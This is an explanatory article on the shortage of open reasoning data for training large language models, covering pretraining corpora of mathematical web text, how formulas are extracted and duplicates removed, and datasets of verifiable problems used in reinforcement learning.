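# The shortage of open reasoning data for training large language models

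## What is reasoning training data, and where in training is it used?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can produce different counts for the same text, so token totals from two projects are only roughly comparable. Reasoning data is any training material meant to teach a model to solve problems that take several steps. It includes mathematical text, worked solutions, problems with checkable answers, and interactive tasks. A model with a good deal of this training is called a reasoning model. Raschka (2026) observes in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that almost all current language models either are reasoning models or offer a reasoning mode.

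Anyone with enough hardware can now download and run many capable reasoning models, but almost none come with the data used to train them. Most public substitutes are smaller, contain easier problems, or are copied from the output of stronger models.

The kind of data that is missing depends on the stage of training, because each stage uses different material. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, published the whole process for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them the easiest to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data used in each stage and the models' scores after it. Other developers vary the details, but the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a newer model with published data, gives the same order of stages.

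Suppose a school buys 18 boxes of pencils, 24 to a box, and shares them equally among 27 classes. How many pencils does each class get? The answer is 16. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, consists of 8,500 problems at about this level, which *OpenWebMath* (Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) describes as solvable by a bright middle-school student. The pencil problem can enter training in four forms.

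### The web page: pretraining and midtraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, and it took over 90 percent of all the computing for Olmo 3. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At this stage, the pencil problem appears on a web page from a homework forum, where a pupil has posted it and somebody has replied that 18 × 24 = 432 and 432 ÷ 27 = 16. The page also contains the site's menus and an argument about notation, and nobody has marked which part is the question and which is the answer. The model learns from the page only because it predicts "16" better if it can in some way divide 432 by 27.

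Pages like this are a small part of pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues assembled 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, of which general web pages made up 76 percent, academic documents 14 percent and code 7 percent. Web pages selected for mathematics made up 2.6 percent. To reach that share, the team drew 152 billion tokens from a pool of 34 billion, so the average page appeared more than four times.

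Small, valuable collections have little effect at this scale, so Ettinger and colleagues saved them for midtraining, a late phase of the same next-token training on a much smaller and richer mix. Their mix contained 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the amount used in earlier training. It was 19 percent mathematics, 20 percent code and 8 percent reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, including wrong turns.

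All the collections in this mix made specifically for mathematics were synthetic, meaning a model wrote or rewrote them. For one collection, the team generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. The pencil problem, for example, could become a problem about crayons in crates or chairs in halls. The team then added solutions as short computer programs and as conversations about those programs.

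In the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the average over three mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 after pretraining to 59.8 after midtraining, and the code average rose from 19.8 to 31.9. Part of the mathematics gain came from training on material tailored to the benchmarks, which were GSM8K, a variant of GSM8K, and MATH. One synthetic collection was derived from MATH's own training problems, and Ai2 had generated another using GSM8K scores to judge the results. This differs from contamination, which is the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. The team used a purpose-built filter to remove those.

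Developers usually end this phase with a short stretch of training on long documents. This prepares the model to produce long reasoning. In later training, Olmo 3's attempts at a single problem averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

### The worked solution: supervised fine-tuning

The stages after this point, which shape the pretrained model, are called post-training. Post-training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to given prompts. Here the pencil problem takes its second form, a question with a worked solution. The solution might multiply 18 by 24, divide by 27, multiply 16 by 27 to check whether any pencils are left over, and then give the answer.

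Language models now write almost all of these solutions. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples at this stage. The largest block, about 753,000 mathematics examples, came from a public collection called OpenThoughts3, whose solutions were written by QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The collection includes each problem 16 times with different solutions, so the block contains about 47,000 distinct problems. For many of the prompts outside mathematics and code, the team used DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese reasoning model, to write the answers.

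Distillation is training one model, the student, on the output of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. All distillation uses synthetic data, but a developer can also make synthetic data without an outside teacher, as DeepSeek did for R1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek generated candidate answers with a partly trained version of R1, kept the best, and included them in a set of about 800,000 samples for fine-tuning.

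Imitating another model's traces helps only up to a point. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their model, Olmo 3, further on traces from Qwen3 32B, a newer Alibaba model, it got worse. They then used those traces in an extra stage called preference tuning. Each training item paired an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from a far weaker model of the same family, and the training pushed Olmo 3 towards the better answer. For the pencil problem, the pair would be a clean solution and a muddled one. Scores rose again on most of the tests. Olmo 3 learned from the difference between the two answers, but the answers still came from other developers' models.

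### The bare answer: reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it according to each attempt's score. The third form of reasoning data, used here, is a question with only its final answer. For the pencil problem, that answer is 16, and the model has to produce the reasoning itself.

A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Common types are answer matchers, test suites for code, and proof checkers. Olmo 3's mathematics verifier cleans up the model's final answer, compares it with the reference answer using algebra software, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar rule-based grader, which reads the final answer from a marked box. Neither grader checks the steps, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation. For code, Olmo 3's verifier runs the model's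 program against test cases. Open-ended conversation has no correct answer to match, so a second language model scores the response between 0 and 1.

The score alone does not drive the learning. The method that Ettinger and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* out of *G* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right three times. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

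This rules out the pencil problem, which a model at this stage will solve every time. Ettinger and colleagues had their smaller model try every candidate problem eight times in advance and discarded those it solved more than five times. They ended with about 105,000 prompts, roughly 30,000 of them mathematical. That set is tiny compared with the data used in earlier stages, but each problem must be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, easy enough for it to succeed sometimes, and supplied with an answer that a machine can check.

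Reinforcement learning improved the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The model scored 66.2 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7 after preference tuning and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. Ai2 then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days and reached 78.1 with the version it released as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training reused the same problems, and Ettinger and colleagues stopped it because they ran short of computing power while scores were still rising. Evidently, a shortage of data was not yet limiting that run.

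Reinforcement learning does not strictly require worked solutions beforehand. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, directly from a pretrained model with rule-based rewards and no fine-tuning on examples. However, the released R1 and Olmo 3 Think both went through a round of fine-tuning first.

### The environment

The fourth form is an environment, which is a repeatable task for an AI agent. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps. An environment has four parts: a world, an intent, tools and a verifier. In the pencil example, the world could be a folder with the school's delivery notes, a list of classes and an empty spreadsheet. The intent is a request to share out the delivery equally. The tools let the agent open files and edit cells. At the end, the verifier passes the spreadsheet if all 27 classes have a row and every row contains 16.

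The arithmetic is the same, but the agent has to find the numbers 18, 24 and 27 itself, and it may go wrong by opening last year's delivery note. Training again uses reinforcement learning, but on a whole sequence of actions instead of a single written answer. A current public example is DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, describes training it entirely in simulated search environments that the institute's researchers generated automatically.

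### Closed, open-weight and open-data models

Developers differ in how much of all this they let others see. With a closed model, the developer keeps both the trained parameters and the training data, and users reach the model only through the developer's service or its partners. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is one. It had the highest score of any publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026 in a comparison by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

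An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data is public. People can run the model, modify it and train it further, but they can't tell from the parameters what data it was trained on. The leader in the same comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026.

An open-data model, such as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is an open-weight model whose training data is also public. Many developers call such models "fully open", a term Ai2's *Olmo 3* uses to mean that training data, code and weights are all publicly available. Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 in December 2025 and has been working on a successor. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, presents new training software as a core system behind the next generation of Olmo. Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus are also open-data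 models. NVIDIA (2026) describes its Nemotron family, which gained a 30-billion-parameter model in August, as having open weights, training data and recipes.

These are exceptions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. *Instella* (2025), a paper on a small open-data model, notes that researchers cannot fully reproduce the results of such releases or check them for contamination, meaning test questions in the training data. Contamination has already made research on reasoning harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards improved an open-weight model as much as correct rewards did. One explanation is that the model's midtraining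 data already contained the test questions. Without the data, outsiders have a hard time telling whether a higher score comes from a better training method or from partly memorized test questions.

An open-data model can still depend on closed data. Ai2 used answers from Qwen3 for preference tuning, and although anyone can read those answers, nobody outside Alibaba can inspect the pretraining and midtraining data used to train Qwen3 to produce them.

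Private mathematical data produced strong results before reasoning models existed. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes how Google made Minerva by continuing to train PaLM, its general language model, on a mathematical dataset. This would now count as midtraining. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, was trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new material, yet Minerva set records on benchmarks such as MATH. Google released neither the model nor the datasets, so Paster and colleagues, who wanted to study such models in the open, first had to build a substitute for Google's collection of mathematical web pages.

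## How much mathematical text is public, and why is more so hard to extract?

In October 2023, Paster and colleagues released OpenWebMath, a public substitute for the mathematical web pages that made up one part of Minerva's training data. It had 14.7 billion tokens from 6.3 million web pages, close to the 17.5 billion tokens in Google's collection. Four months later DeepSeek described a corpus eight times as large as OpenWebMath, and by September 2024 Alibaba had one of more than a trillion tokens, but neither company released its data.

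The table below lists the main corpora by date. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) survey the earlier ones and each introduce a new one. The figures for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's corpora come from papers by the teams that built them, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The newest entry comes from the documentation of *UltraData-Math* (2026), a dataset by researchers at Chinese universities and the company ModelBest.

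| Corpus | Date | Tokens (billions) | Public? | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva (Google) | 2022 | 38.5 | No | Web pages, research papers |
| OpenWebMath | Oct 2023 | 14.7 | Yes | Web pages |
| MathPile | Dec 2023 | 9.5 | Yes | Mostly research papers |
| DeepSeekMath | Feb 2024 | 120 | No | Web pages |
| Qwen Math Corpus v1 (Alibaba) | 2024 | about 700 | No | Web pages, code, encyclopedias, exam questions, synthetic text |
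| InfiMM-WebMath | Sep 2024 | 40 | Yes | Web pages with images |
| Qwen Math Corpus v2 (Alibaba) | Sep 2024 | over 1,000 | No | As v1, with books and more synthetic text |
| FineMath | Dec 2024 | 34 | Yes | Web pages |
| MegaMath | Apr 2025 | 371.6 | Yes | Web pages, code, 64.5 synthetic |
| Nemotron-CC-Math (NVIDIA) | 2025 | 133 | Yes | Web pages |
| UltraData-Math | Feb 2026 | 292 | Yes | Web pages, 88 synthetic |

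In September 2024, Alibaba's second corpus was about 68 times the size of OpenWebMath and 25 times the size of InfiMM-WebMath, then the largest public corpus in the table. The release of MegaMath seven months later narrowed the gap, leaving Alibaba's corpus 2.7 times the size of the largest public one. MegaMath is three times the size of DeepSeek's corpus. UltraData-Math came out ten months after MegaMath and is smaller.

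### Why the totals mislead

Token counts vary slightly with the tokenizer. Using DeepSeek's tokenizer, Shao and colleagues counted 13.6 billion tokens in OpenWebMath instead of 14.7 billion, and 8.9 billion in MathPile instead of 9.5 billion. These differences of 6 to 8 percent matter little beside a ratio of 25, but other discrepancies are larger. InfiMM-WebMath has 40 billion tokens according to its full name, while Zhou and colleagues list it at 55 billion, which would lower the ratio to 18.

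Synthetic text matters more. Models wrote 64.5 billion of MegaMath's tokens, or 17 percent, and another 15.1 billion are polished versions of web pages already in the total. Excluding both leaves 292 billion tokens of human-written web text and code. Alibaba's trillion is 3.4 times as much, but it is partly synthetic too. Yang and colleagues used one of Alibaba's general models to write question-and-answer pairs for the first corpus, then a stronger mathematical model to write more for the second. They don't report what share of the trillion is synthetic. If it were a third, the human-written remainder would be a little over twice MegaMath's.

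UltraData-Math's token count needs a similar correction. Its middle tier of 33.7 billion tokens was selected from its lowest tier of 170.5 billion, so the dataset has at most 258.5 billion distinct tokens. Models wrote or rewrote 88 billion of those.

The public rows of the table add up to about 895 billion tokens, close to Alibaba's trillion, but the datasets overlap, so this total counts many pages several times. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, for example, built Nemotron-CC-Math from the web addresses in OpenWebMath, InfiMM-WebMath, FineMath and MegaMath, so it offers cleaner copies of pages that other teams had already found.

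*K2-V2* (2025), a report on a 70-billion-parameter open-data model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a better guide to how much mathematical text is public. The model's builders pooled material from MegaMath, InfiMM-WebMath, OpenWebMath, MathPile and a smaller set. The listed sizes of the four named corpora add up to 436 billion tokens, but the pool came to about 344 billion. The builders removed duplicates throughout their training data, which probably accounts for much of the 92 billion difference.

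The more selective collections overlap less. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found only 97,788 pages that appear in all four of OpenWebMath, FineMath, MegaMath's polished subset and their own corpus. The filters evidently select quite different pages.

### From a saved web page to a training document

The public web corpora all start from Common Crawl, an open archive of more than 300 billion saved web pages. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues estimate that less than 1 percent of it is mathematical. That fraction is hard to find, and for years the standard tools were bad at extracting the mathematics intact.

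A visitor to a web page about the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 sees a typeset formula, but the page's saved HTML source may contain that formula in any of half a dozen forms. It may be an image whose web address contains the formula, or it may be written in MathML, a markup language for mathematics. Most often, Paster and colleagues found, the author has typed it between dollar signs or similar marks, and a script called MathJax typesets it when the page opens in a browser. Common Crawl saves the page without the script's changes, so an extraction program has to detect that the page uses MathJax, identify which marks the author chose, and avoid mistaking a price in dollars for the start of an equation.

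For its Minerva model, Google reported taking equations from a few specific kinds of HTML tag. Paster and colleagues tried the same approach on Common Crawl and found hardly any such tags. They suspect Google's saved copies of web pages differ from the public ones. If so, Google had an easier task, and its published method was of limited use to anyone without Google's copies.

General-purpose extraction programs were built for news articles and blog posts. One of the most popular, trafilatura, discards MathML elements, which can leave a sentence reading "the equation has the roots and". Smaller losses can be worse because they are harder to notice. For example, if a program drops the superscript tag, 10⁶ becomes 106.

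Zhou and colleagues built MegaMath's web part from 99 crawls made between 2014 and 2024. They discarded pages from unsuitable sites and pages not in English. Before extracting any text, they converted the MathML, superscripts, subscripts and special symbols in each page's HTML into LaTeX, the plain-text notation in which mathematicians write formulas. In LaTeX the equation above is `x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0`, which can be extracted like any other text. A fast extractor called Resiliparse then produced a rough version of every page.

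A classifier then picked out the mathematical pages. At this scale it has to use very little compute, so most teams use fastText, a small program that scores a text by its words and short word sequences. Teams usually start by training it on example pages, some mathematical and some random. Zhou and colleagues took their first mathematical examples from OpenWebMath. Their classifier worked well on the single crawl they had used for development but less well on the other 98. They retrained it on pages from every crawl, which a large language model had graded for mathematical content, and added worked solutions to the examples. On material unlike the training pages, such as textbooks and Wikipedia articles, its F1 score, which falls with both missed pages and false alarms, rose from 81.8 to 98.8 percent. The weakness had not shown up in the usual test on familiar material, where the classifier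 scored over 90 percent from the start.

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had already faced the same difficulty, and they also began with OpenWebMath. After a first pass, they grouped the pages they had found by website. If the classifier had picked more than 10 percent of a site's pages, people used the site's web addresses to mark its mathematical sections, and the pages the classifier had missed there became new training examples. The team stopped after four rounds, with 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens, because nearly 98 percent of the material in the last round was already in the previous round's collection.

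The web held much more mathematics than DeepSeek's loop collected. MegaMath's web part has 106.5 million pages, all in English, whereas DeepSeek's corpus also includes Chinese. The loop had run out of pages that its own classifier could recognise and rank highly. DeepSeek started from public web pages and a public seed dataset, and Shao and colleagues published the recipe. The company withheld only the finished corpus.

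### Removing duplicates, and the second pass

Common Crawl saves many pages again and again, and websites copy each other. Comparing every page with every other is impossible with this many documents, so Zhou and colleagues used a standard shortcut called MinHash. It turns each page into *r* groups of *b* short fingerprints and treats two pages as possible duplicates if all the fingerprints match in at least one group. Let *S* be the similarity of two pages, meaning the number of text fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two together. The chance that the method catches the pair is

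*P* = 1 − (1 − *S*ᵇ)ʳ

Zhou and colleagues chose 11 groups of 10, which catches about 1 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.5, 47 percent at 0.75 and 99 percent at 0.9. The method therefore removes near copies but keeps different pages on the same subject.

The settings greatly affect the size of the corpus, and a larger corpus is not always better. Zhou and colleagues tried six settings on the crawls from 2014 and trained a small model on the text each one kept. The strictest kept 16 billion tokens and the loosest kept 30 billion, nearly twice as many from the same crawls. Both led to worse scores than the chosen setting, which kept 26 billion.

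Zhou and colleagues then went back to the original HTML of the surviving pages, repaired the formulas again, and ran trafilatura, which is slower than Resiliparse but removes more menus and other clutter. The retrained classifier made the final selection. Because they had already filtered the pages, the slower extractor ran on only a small fraction of the archive.

Zhou and colleagues measured the value of the repairs separately. They took mathematical pages from one 2024 crawl, extracted them in three ways, and continued training a model of about a billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of each version. Before this training, the model averaged 11.2 on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average rose to 22.0 with ordinary trafilatura text, with formulas missing, and to 23.8 with trafilatura on repaired HTML. Resiliparse on the same repaired HTML reached only 22.5 because it let more clutter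 through.

The repairs took a lot of engineering and added 1.8 points, while training on mathematical pages at all, even with formulas missing, added 10.8. The test probably understates how much missing formulas matter for harder mathematics. Four of the five benchmarks consist of school word problems, such as sharing 18 boxes of 24 pencils among 27 classes, which need almost no notation. The model was also very small.

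### Rendering the page and cleaning it with a language model

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues started from web addresses that other teams had collected and retrieved about 230 million pages from Common Crawl. They had given up on training a better classifier because their attempts to catch more technical pages let in far too many irrelevant ones. They opened each page in Lynx, a text-only web browser, instead of writing rules for every way of encoding a formula. Lynx lays out a page much as a reader would see it, with the equations and the indentation of computer code in place. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then removed the menus and headers that Lynx had kept, rewrote every formula in LaTeX and corrected typing errors.

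The FineMath classifier graded the cleaned pages from 0 to 5 for clear, educational reasoning. Pages graded 3 or higher make up the 133-billion-token corpus, which includes a 52-billion-token subset of pages graded 4 or higher.

To test the corpus, the team trained a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on another 300 billion tokens, drawing 30 percent of them from a different mathematical corpus in each run. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the model scored 44.2 with Nemotron-CC-Math, 34.6 with FineMath, 34.2 with OpenWebMath and 31.6 with MegaMath's web part. GSM8K scores varied much less, ranging only from 76.4 with OpenWebMath to 80.1 with Nemotron-CC-Math. The model's coding also improved, apparently because the method preserves program listings that earlier methods had mangled.

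Nemotron-CC-Math's 12.6-point lead over MegaMath on MATH overstates the benefit of better extraction, because the experiment compares whole datasets. Nemotron-CC-Math contains only pages with good grades, while MegaMath's web part includes pages of all grades. FineMath is a fairer comparison because it uses the same grading and cut-off, and there the lead is 9.6 points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because each run used 90 billion mathematical tokens, enough to go through FineMath's 34 billion more than twice but not enough to get through Nemotron-CC-Math once.

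Oddly, the model trained on OpenWebMath did better on MATH than the one trained on MegaMath's web part, which is 18 times as large. The same 90 billion tokens meant about six passes through OpenWebMath but at most one through MegaMath's web part. On GSM8K, the OpenWebMath model did worse. A corpus can evidently be many times larger than another without being much more useful, which is a stronger reason to distrust the table's ratios than anything to do with tokenizers.

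Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues made one comparison of extraction alone. They sampled 100 pages found in all four collections and had a language model, GPT-5.1, grade each version from 0 to 3. For preserving mathematics, their version averaged 2.55, compared with 2.31 for FineMath, 2.28 for OpenWebMath and 1.85 for MegaMath's polished subset. Theirs scored slightly below FineMath and OpenWebMath on faithfulness to the original, a drawback of letting a model edit the text. However, the original used for grading was the page as rendered by Lynx, which may have favoured their method, the only one that uses Lynx.

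The cleaning step doesn't need an especially powerful model. On a sample of 7 million pages, text cleaned by Phi-4 gave better mathematics scores than text cleaned by DeepSeek-V3, a model nearly 50 times its size. Paster and colleagues used hand-written rules to tackle this problem in 2023, but two years later open developers could use a mid-sized model that anyone can download, provided they had the computing power to run it over hundreds of millions of pages.

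### Research papers helped less than expected

The preprint server arXiv is an obvious alternative to messy web pages. It holds a vast number of research papers, many with their original LaTeX files, which preserve every formula. Minerva's training data included arXiv papers, which also make up more than 85 percent of MathPile.

Shao and colleagues tested arXiv papers on their own and found almost no benefit. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for 150 billion tokens on MathPile, and another on a 28-billion-token collection of arXiv papers. Without any mathematical training, the model scored 2.9 percent on GSM8K and 3.0 percent on MATH. It scored 2.7 and 3.3 after training on MathPile, and 3.3 and 3.4 after training on the larger collection. The same amount of training on OpenWebMath gave 11.5 and 8.9. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on code got slightly worse on both benchmarks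 after training on either set of papers. Its success rate at writing formal proofs for a proof checker also fell, from 21.7 percent to 16.4 with MathPile and 11.9 with the larger collection.

Shao and colleagues rightly advise caution about this finding. They didn't test larger models or papers mixed with other text. A run of 150 billion tokens also repeats MathPile about 17 times, far more than normal training would. And the benchmarks were mostly at school or competition level, far from the subject matter of the papers. DeepSeek still made papers 10 percent of the mix for its final model. The experiments do show that clean formulas aren't enough, and that a small model learns to solve ordinary problems much better from forum answers and teaching pages than from research papers. They leave open whether papers help today's far larger models with research mathematics.

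### How much text is left?

General corpora drawn from the same archive give a sense of the total. *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of the best known, FineWeb, was built. Its builders started with 96 crawls, which yielded about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Removing duplicates within each crawl left 20 trillion, and further filters left 15 trillion. The builders of K2-V2 removed duplicates across 99 crawls at once and kept 3.5 trillion words of English, or roughly 4.7 trillion tokens. Common Crawl therefore holds between about 5 and 20 trillion tokens of usable English text, depending mostly on how duplicates are handled. MegaMath's web part is 2 percent of the size of FineWeb and nearly 6 percent of the size of K2-V2's English text.

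K2-V2 alone used about 12 trillion tokens in pretraining, some of them synthetic and some deliberately repeated. Developers already use nearly all the English text in this archive. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that good public text is growing scarce and that further progress has to come from processing it better.

The best mathematical text is scarcer still. FineMath was built from 7.1 billion pages on promising websites, containing 6.5 trillion tokens. About half a percent of those tokens, 34 billion, passed grading, and only 10 billion received the top grades.

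These estimates are a lower bound on the total stock of public text because they leave out most books, other languages, and anything Common Crawl never saved. Private corpora can still differ from public ones in how much of this material they include. Alibaba's second corpus added books and a good deal of Chinese material. Training on DeepSeek's corpus raised the small test model's score on a Chinese benchmark of school problems from 12.3 to 41.5 percent, while training on OpenWebMath raised it to 16.8 percent. MegaMath, the largest public corpus in the table, is English only, though UltraData-Math includes Chinese.

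The stock of public mathematical text also changes over time. When Zhou and colleagues trained small models separately on highly graded pages from each year, the models trained on 2024 pages averaged a score of 31.9, and those trained on 2014 pages averaged 18.6. Newer pages seem to be better training material, perhaps partly because their formulas are easier to recover.

### Is the difference closing?

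The gap between public and private collections of mathematical text has largely closed for English web pages. Public and private teams can mine the same archive, the methods are published, and public extraction in 2025 was probably better than what DeepSeek had in early 2024. The private figures in the table stop in September 2024. Alibaba and DeepSeek have probably kept collecting since then, but nobody outside the companies can check how much their corpora have changed.

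Open projects in 2026 have mostly reworked text that was already public. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a pretraining mix with parts of MegaMath and refined versions of Nemotron-CC-Math. *DataOrchestra* (2026) presents a method for choosing how to clean each document and draws on OpenWebMath and MegaMath. Its experiments needed 40 billion tokens from each source, but OpenWebMath was too small to supply that many.

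Licences can force a team to redo work that others have already published. An enlarged successor to MegaMath's polished subset has 79.4 billion tokens of text selected and rewritten by Meta's Llama 3.1. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), Meta's terms might restrict models trained on that text, which would conflict with the project's policy of open release. The LLM-jp team therefore rebuilt the corpus with an open-weight model from OpenAI, which produced 67.4 billion tokens.

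Filtering the same pages further seems unlikely to help much. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each tier of UltraData-Math and averaged its scores on GSM8K and a 500-problem sample of MATH. The average was 41.2 for the broad web tier, 41.1 for the tier of selected pages, and 49.4 for the synthetic tier, in which models had turned web pages into exercises, dialogues and textbook passages.

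Recent growth has come from text that models write or rewrite. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a model built for mathematics, describes a pretraining mixture of 346 billion tokens, close to MegaMath's total. One part consists of model-written textbook chapters, lecture notes and lessons, and about 40 percent of the web part is text that models rewrote.

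## Why do hard problems with checkable answers run out?

Tests with MegaMath's pages showed that a web page can improve a model even if its formulas are missing. A problem for reinforcement learning has to meet stricter conditions. It needs a checkable answer and a difficulty that suits the model being trained, and it must not overlap with the benchmarks used later. Few public problems meet all these conditions, and more of them become too easy as models improve.

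### The public supply

The early sets of math problems were small. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and MATH has 7,500. In 2024 NuminaMath collected about 860,000 problems with solutions. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) rated the difficulty of public sets on a scale from 1 to 9 in *DeepMath-103K* and found most of NuminaMath at the lower levels, so the description of it as competition-level in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) is generous.

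The table lists some of the main datasets. Many of the sizes come from *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers datasets for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The figures for three others come from the papers that introduced them: *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025), *Nemotron-Math* (2025) and *ResearchMath-14K* (2026).

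| Set | Year | Distinct problems | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | 7,473 | School word problems |
| MATH | 2021 | 7,500 | Competition problems |
| NuminaMath | 2024 | about 860,000 | School, competition and model-written problems |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 2024 | about 600,000 | Almost all model-written |
| Big-Math (processed version) | 2025 | 216,000 | Mixed |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 2025 | 17,000 | Problems with whole-number answers |
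| DeepMath-103K | 2025 | 103,000 | Mostly forum questions |
| Skywork-OR1 | 2025 | 105,000 | Mixed |
| Nemotron-Math | 2025 | 347,000 | Forum problems |
| ResearchMath-14K | 2026 | 14,056 | Research-level problems without verified answers |

Adding up these rows would count many problems more than once, because most of the sets share problems. Huang and colleagues traced problems through 18 public collections, matching them first by exact wording and then by similarity of meaning. Together the collections have about 3.7 million entries but only 1.45 million different problems, and more than 99 percent of those come from just 20 original sources. Models wrote about 455,000 of the different problems. The largest source is Chinese school mathematics, with 342,000 problems. The AMC and AIME, the American contests that researchers use most often as tests, supply about 10,000.

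Even 1.45 million is probably too high. That count includes 14,869 problems attributed to GSM8K, which has only about 8,500 including its test questions, so the matching must have missed some reworded copies.

DeepMath-103K adds an unusual amount of new material. Most of it comes from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer forum, and the paper reports that about 83,000 of the dataset's problems appeared in none of five other popular sets.

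### Many solutions to few problems

The advertised size of a dataset often counts solutions rather than distinct problems. OpenMathInstruct-2 has 14 million question-solution pairs but only about 600,000 distinct questions, or roughly 23 solutions to each. A large Llama model generated 592,000 of those questions by imitating ones in GSM8K and MATH. Nemotron-Math has 7.5 million solutions to 347,000 problems, or about 22 to each.

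A developer can easily generate extra solutions by running a model on the same question again, but they are less useful than new questions. When Toshniwal and colleagues raised the number of distinct questions from 1,000 to 6,500 while keeping the number of training pairs fixed, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose by 10.5 points. Removing the 6 to 12 percent of solutions that other models judged faulty brought no clear gain.

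The difference matters even more in reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the written solutions. For that purpose, OpenMathInstruct-2 is at most a set of 600,000 problems, most of them similar to school and competition questions that current models solve easily.

### From 2.9 million questions to 95,000

He and colleagues started DeepMath-103K with 2,869,000 raw questions and kept 95,000, or 3.3 percent. They applied their filters in this order.

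**Contamination.** For each question, a program found the five most similar questions in a long list of benchmarks, and a language model then checked whether any of them was a paraphrase. The raw pool contained matches for 90 percent of the 2024 AIME and 76.6 percent of a widely used 500-problem sample of MATH. These matches include related problems as well as copies. In one published example, the forum question is about the number of routes across a 20 × 20 grid, while the AIME question is about the number of paths on an 8 × 8 grid that change direction exactly four times. The filter removed the forum question even though solving it wouldn't reveal the AIME answer.

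GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the difficulty of each question six times, and He and colleagues kept only questions with an average rating of 5 or more. When they left out this filter, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data fell from 52.5 to 49.1.

GPT-4o discarded types of question without a single checkable answer, and rewrote conversational questions so that each had one number or expression as its answer.

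To check correctness, the team had DeepSeek-R1 answer every remaining question three times. They kept a question only if all three answers matched each other and the original source's answer, where there was one.

The correctness check removes hard problems more often than easy ones. If R1 solves a problem half the time, three independent attempts all succeed only one time in eight, so the check discards seven out of eight such problems, although they would be ideal for training a model of R1's strength. The remaining problems are mostly ones R1 could solve reliably in early 2025, and far stronger models are now in use.

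Agreement on the answer doesn't guarantee a sound question either. The sample problem in the DeepMath-103K paper asks for an integral around an ellipse and says the vector field is undefined at (0, 1), but the formula is undefined at (1, 0). Both points lie inside the ellipse, so the answer of 2π is still right and comparing answers couldn't reveal the error.

The team added 8,000 easier problems from an existing set to reach 103,000. The whole process cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and used 127,000 GPU hours, or about $1.45 and 80 minutes of GPU time for each of the 95,000 surviving problems. Few of the problems are very hard. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) looked for the hardest problems available and found only 5,399 in DeepMath-103K rated 8.5 or higher. Skywork-OR1 yielded 6,702 that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved less than 19 percent of the time.

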